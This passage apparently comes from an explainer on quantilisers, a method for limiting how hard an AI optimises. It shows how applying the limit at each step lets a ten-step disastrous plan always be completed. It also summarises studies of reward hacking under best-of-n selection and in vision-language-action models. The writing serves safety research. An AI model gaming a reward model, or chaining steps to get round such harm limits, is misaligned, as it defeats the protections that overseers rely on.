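The limit can also disappear over a series of choices. A disastrous plan might have ten steps, each of which an ordinary person would take 10% of the time. Someone choosing independently at each step would complete the plan once in 10 billion tries. But if the disastrous step makes up exactly the top 10% of the system's ranking each time, a quantiliser that applies *q* = 0.1 at every step will always complete the plan. Ranking whole plans instead would restore the tenfold limit but give the system much less freedom to improve each step. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

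The proven limit on harm also depends on the distribution of ordinary actions. An AI trained to imitate people may reproduce their common behaviour well but give too much probability to strange actions that nobody would take. The proof limits harm relative to this imitation, not to real people.

Researchers have tested simpler ways to limit selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-*n*, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. It also shows that an algorithm for choosing the right strength can reduce the damage. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead tests lowering the scores of unusual answers, because the reward model is most likely to be wrong about them. This works only if the measure of unusualness catches the bad answers without penalising good ones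 too much.

These methods don't always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into actions. The researchers generated 75 candidate actions and picked one at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always choosing the top one. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations for every type of scoring error.

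Limits on optimisation also make good surprises less likely. With *q* = 0.01, an AI has at most a one in 10,000 chance of taking an action that people would take once in a million times, whether that action is a new way to crash a market or to cure a disease.
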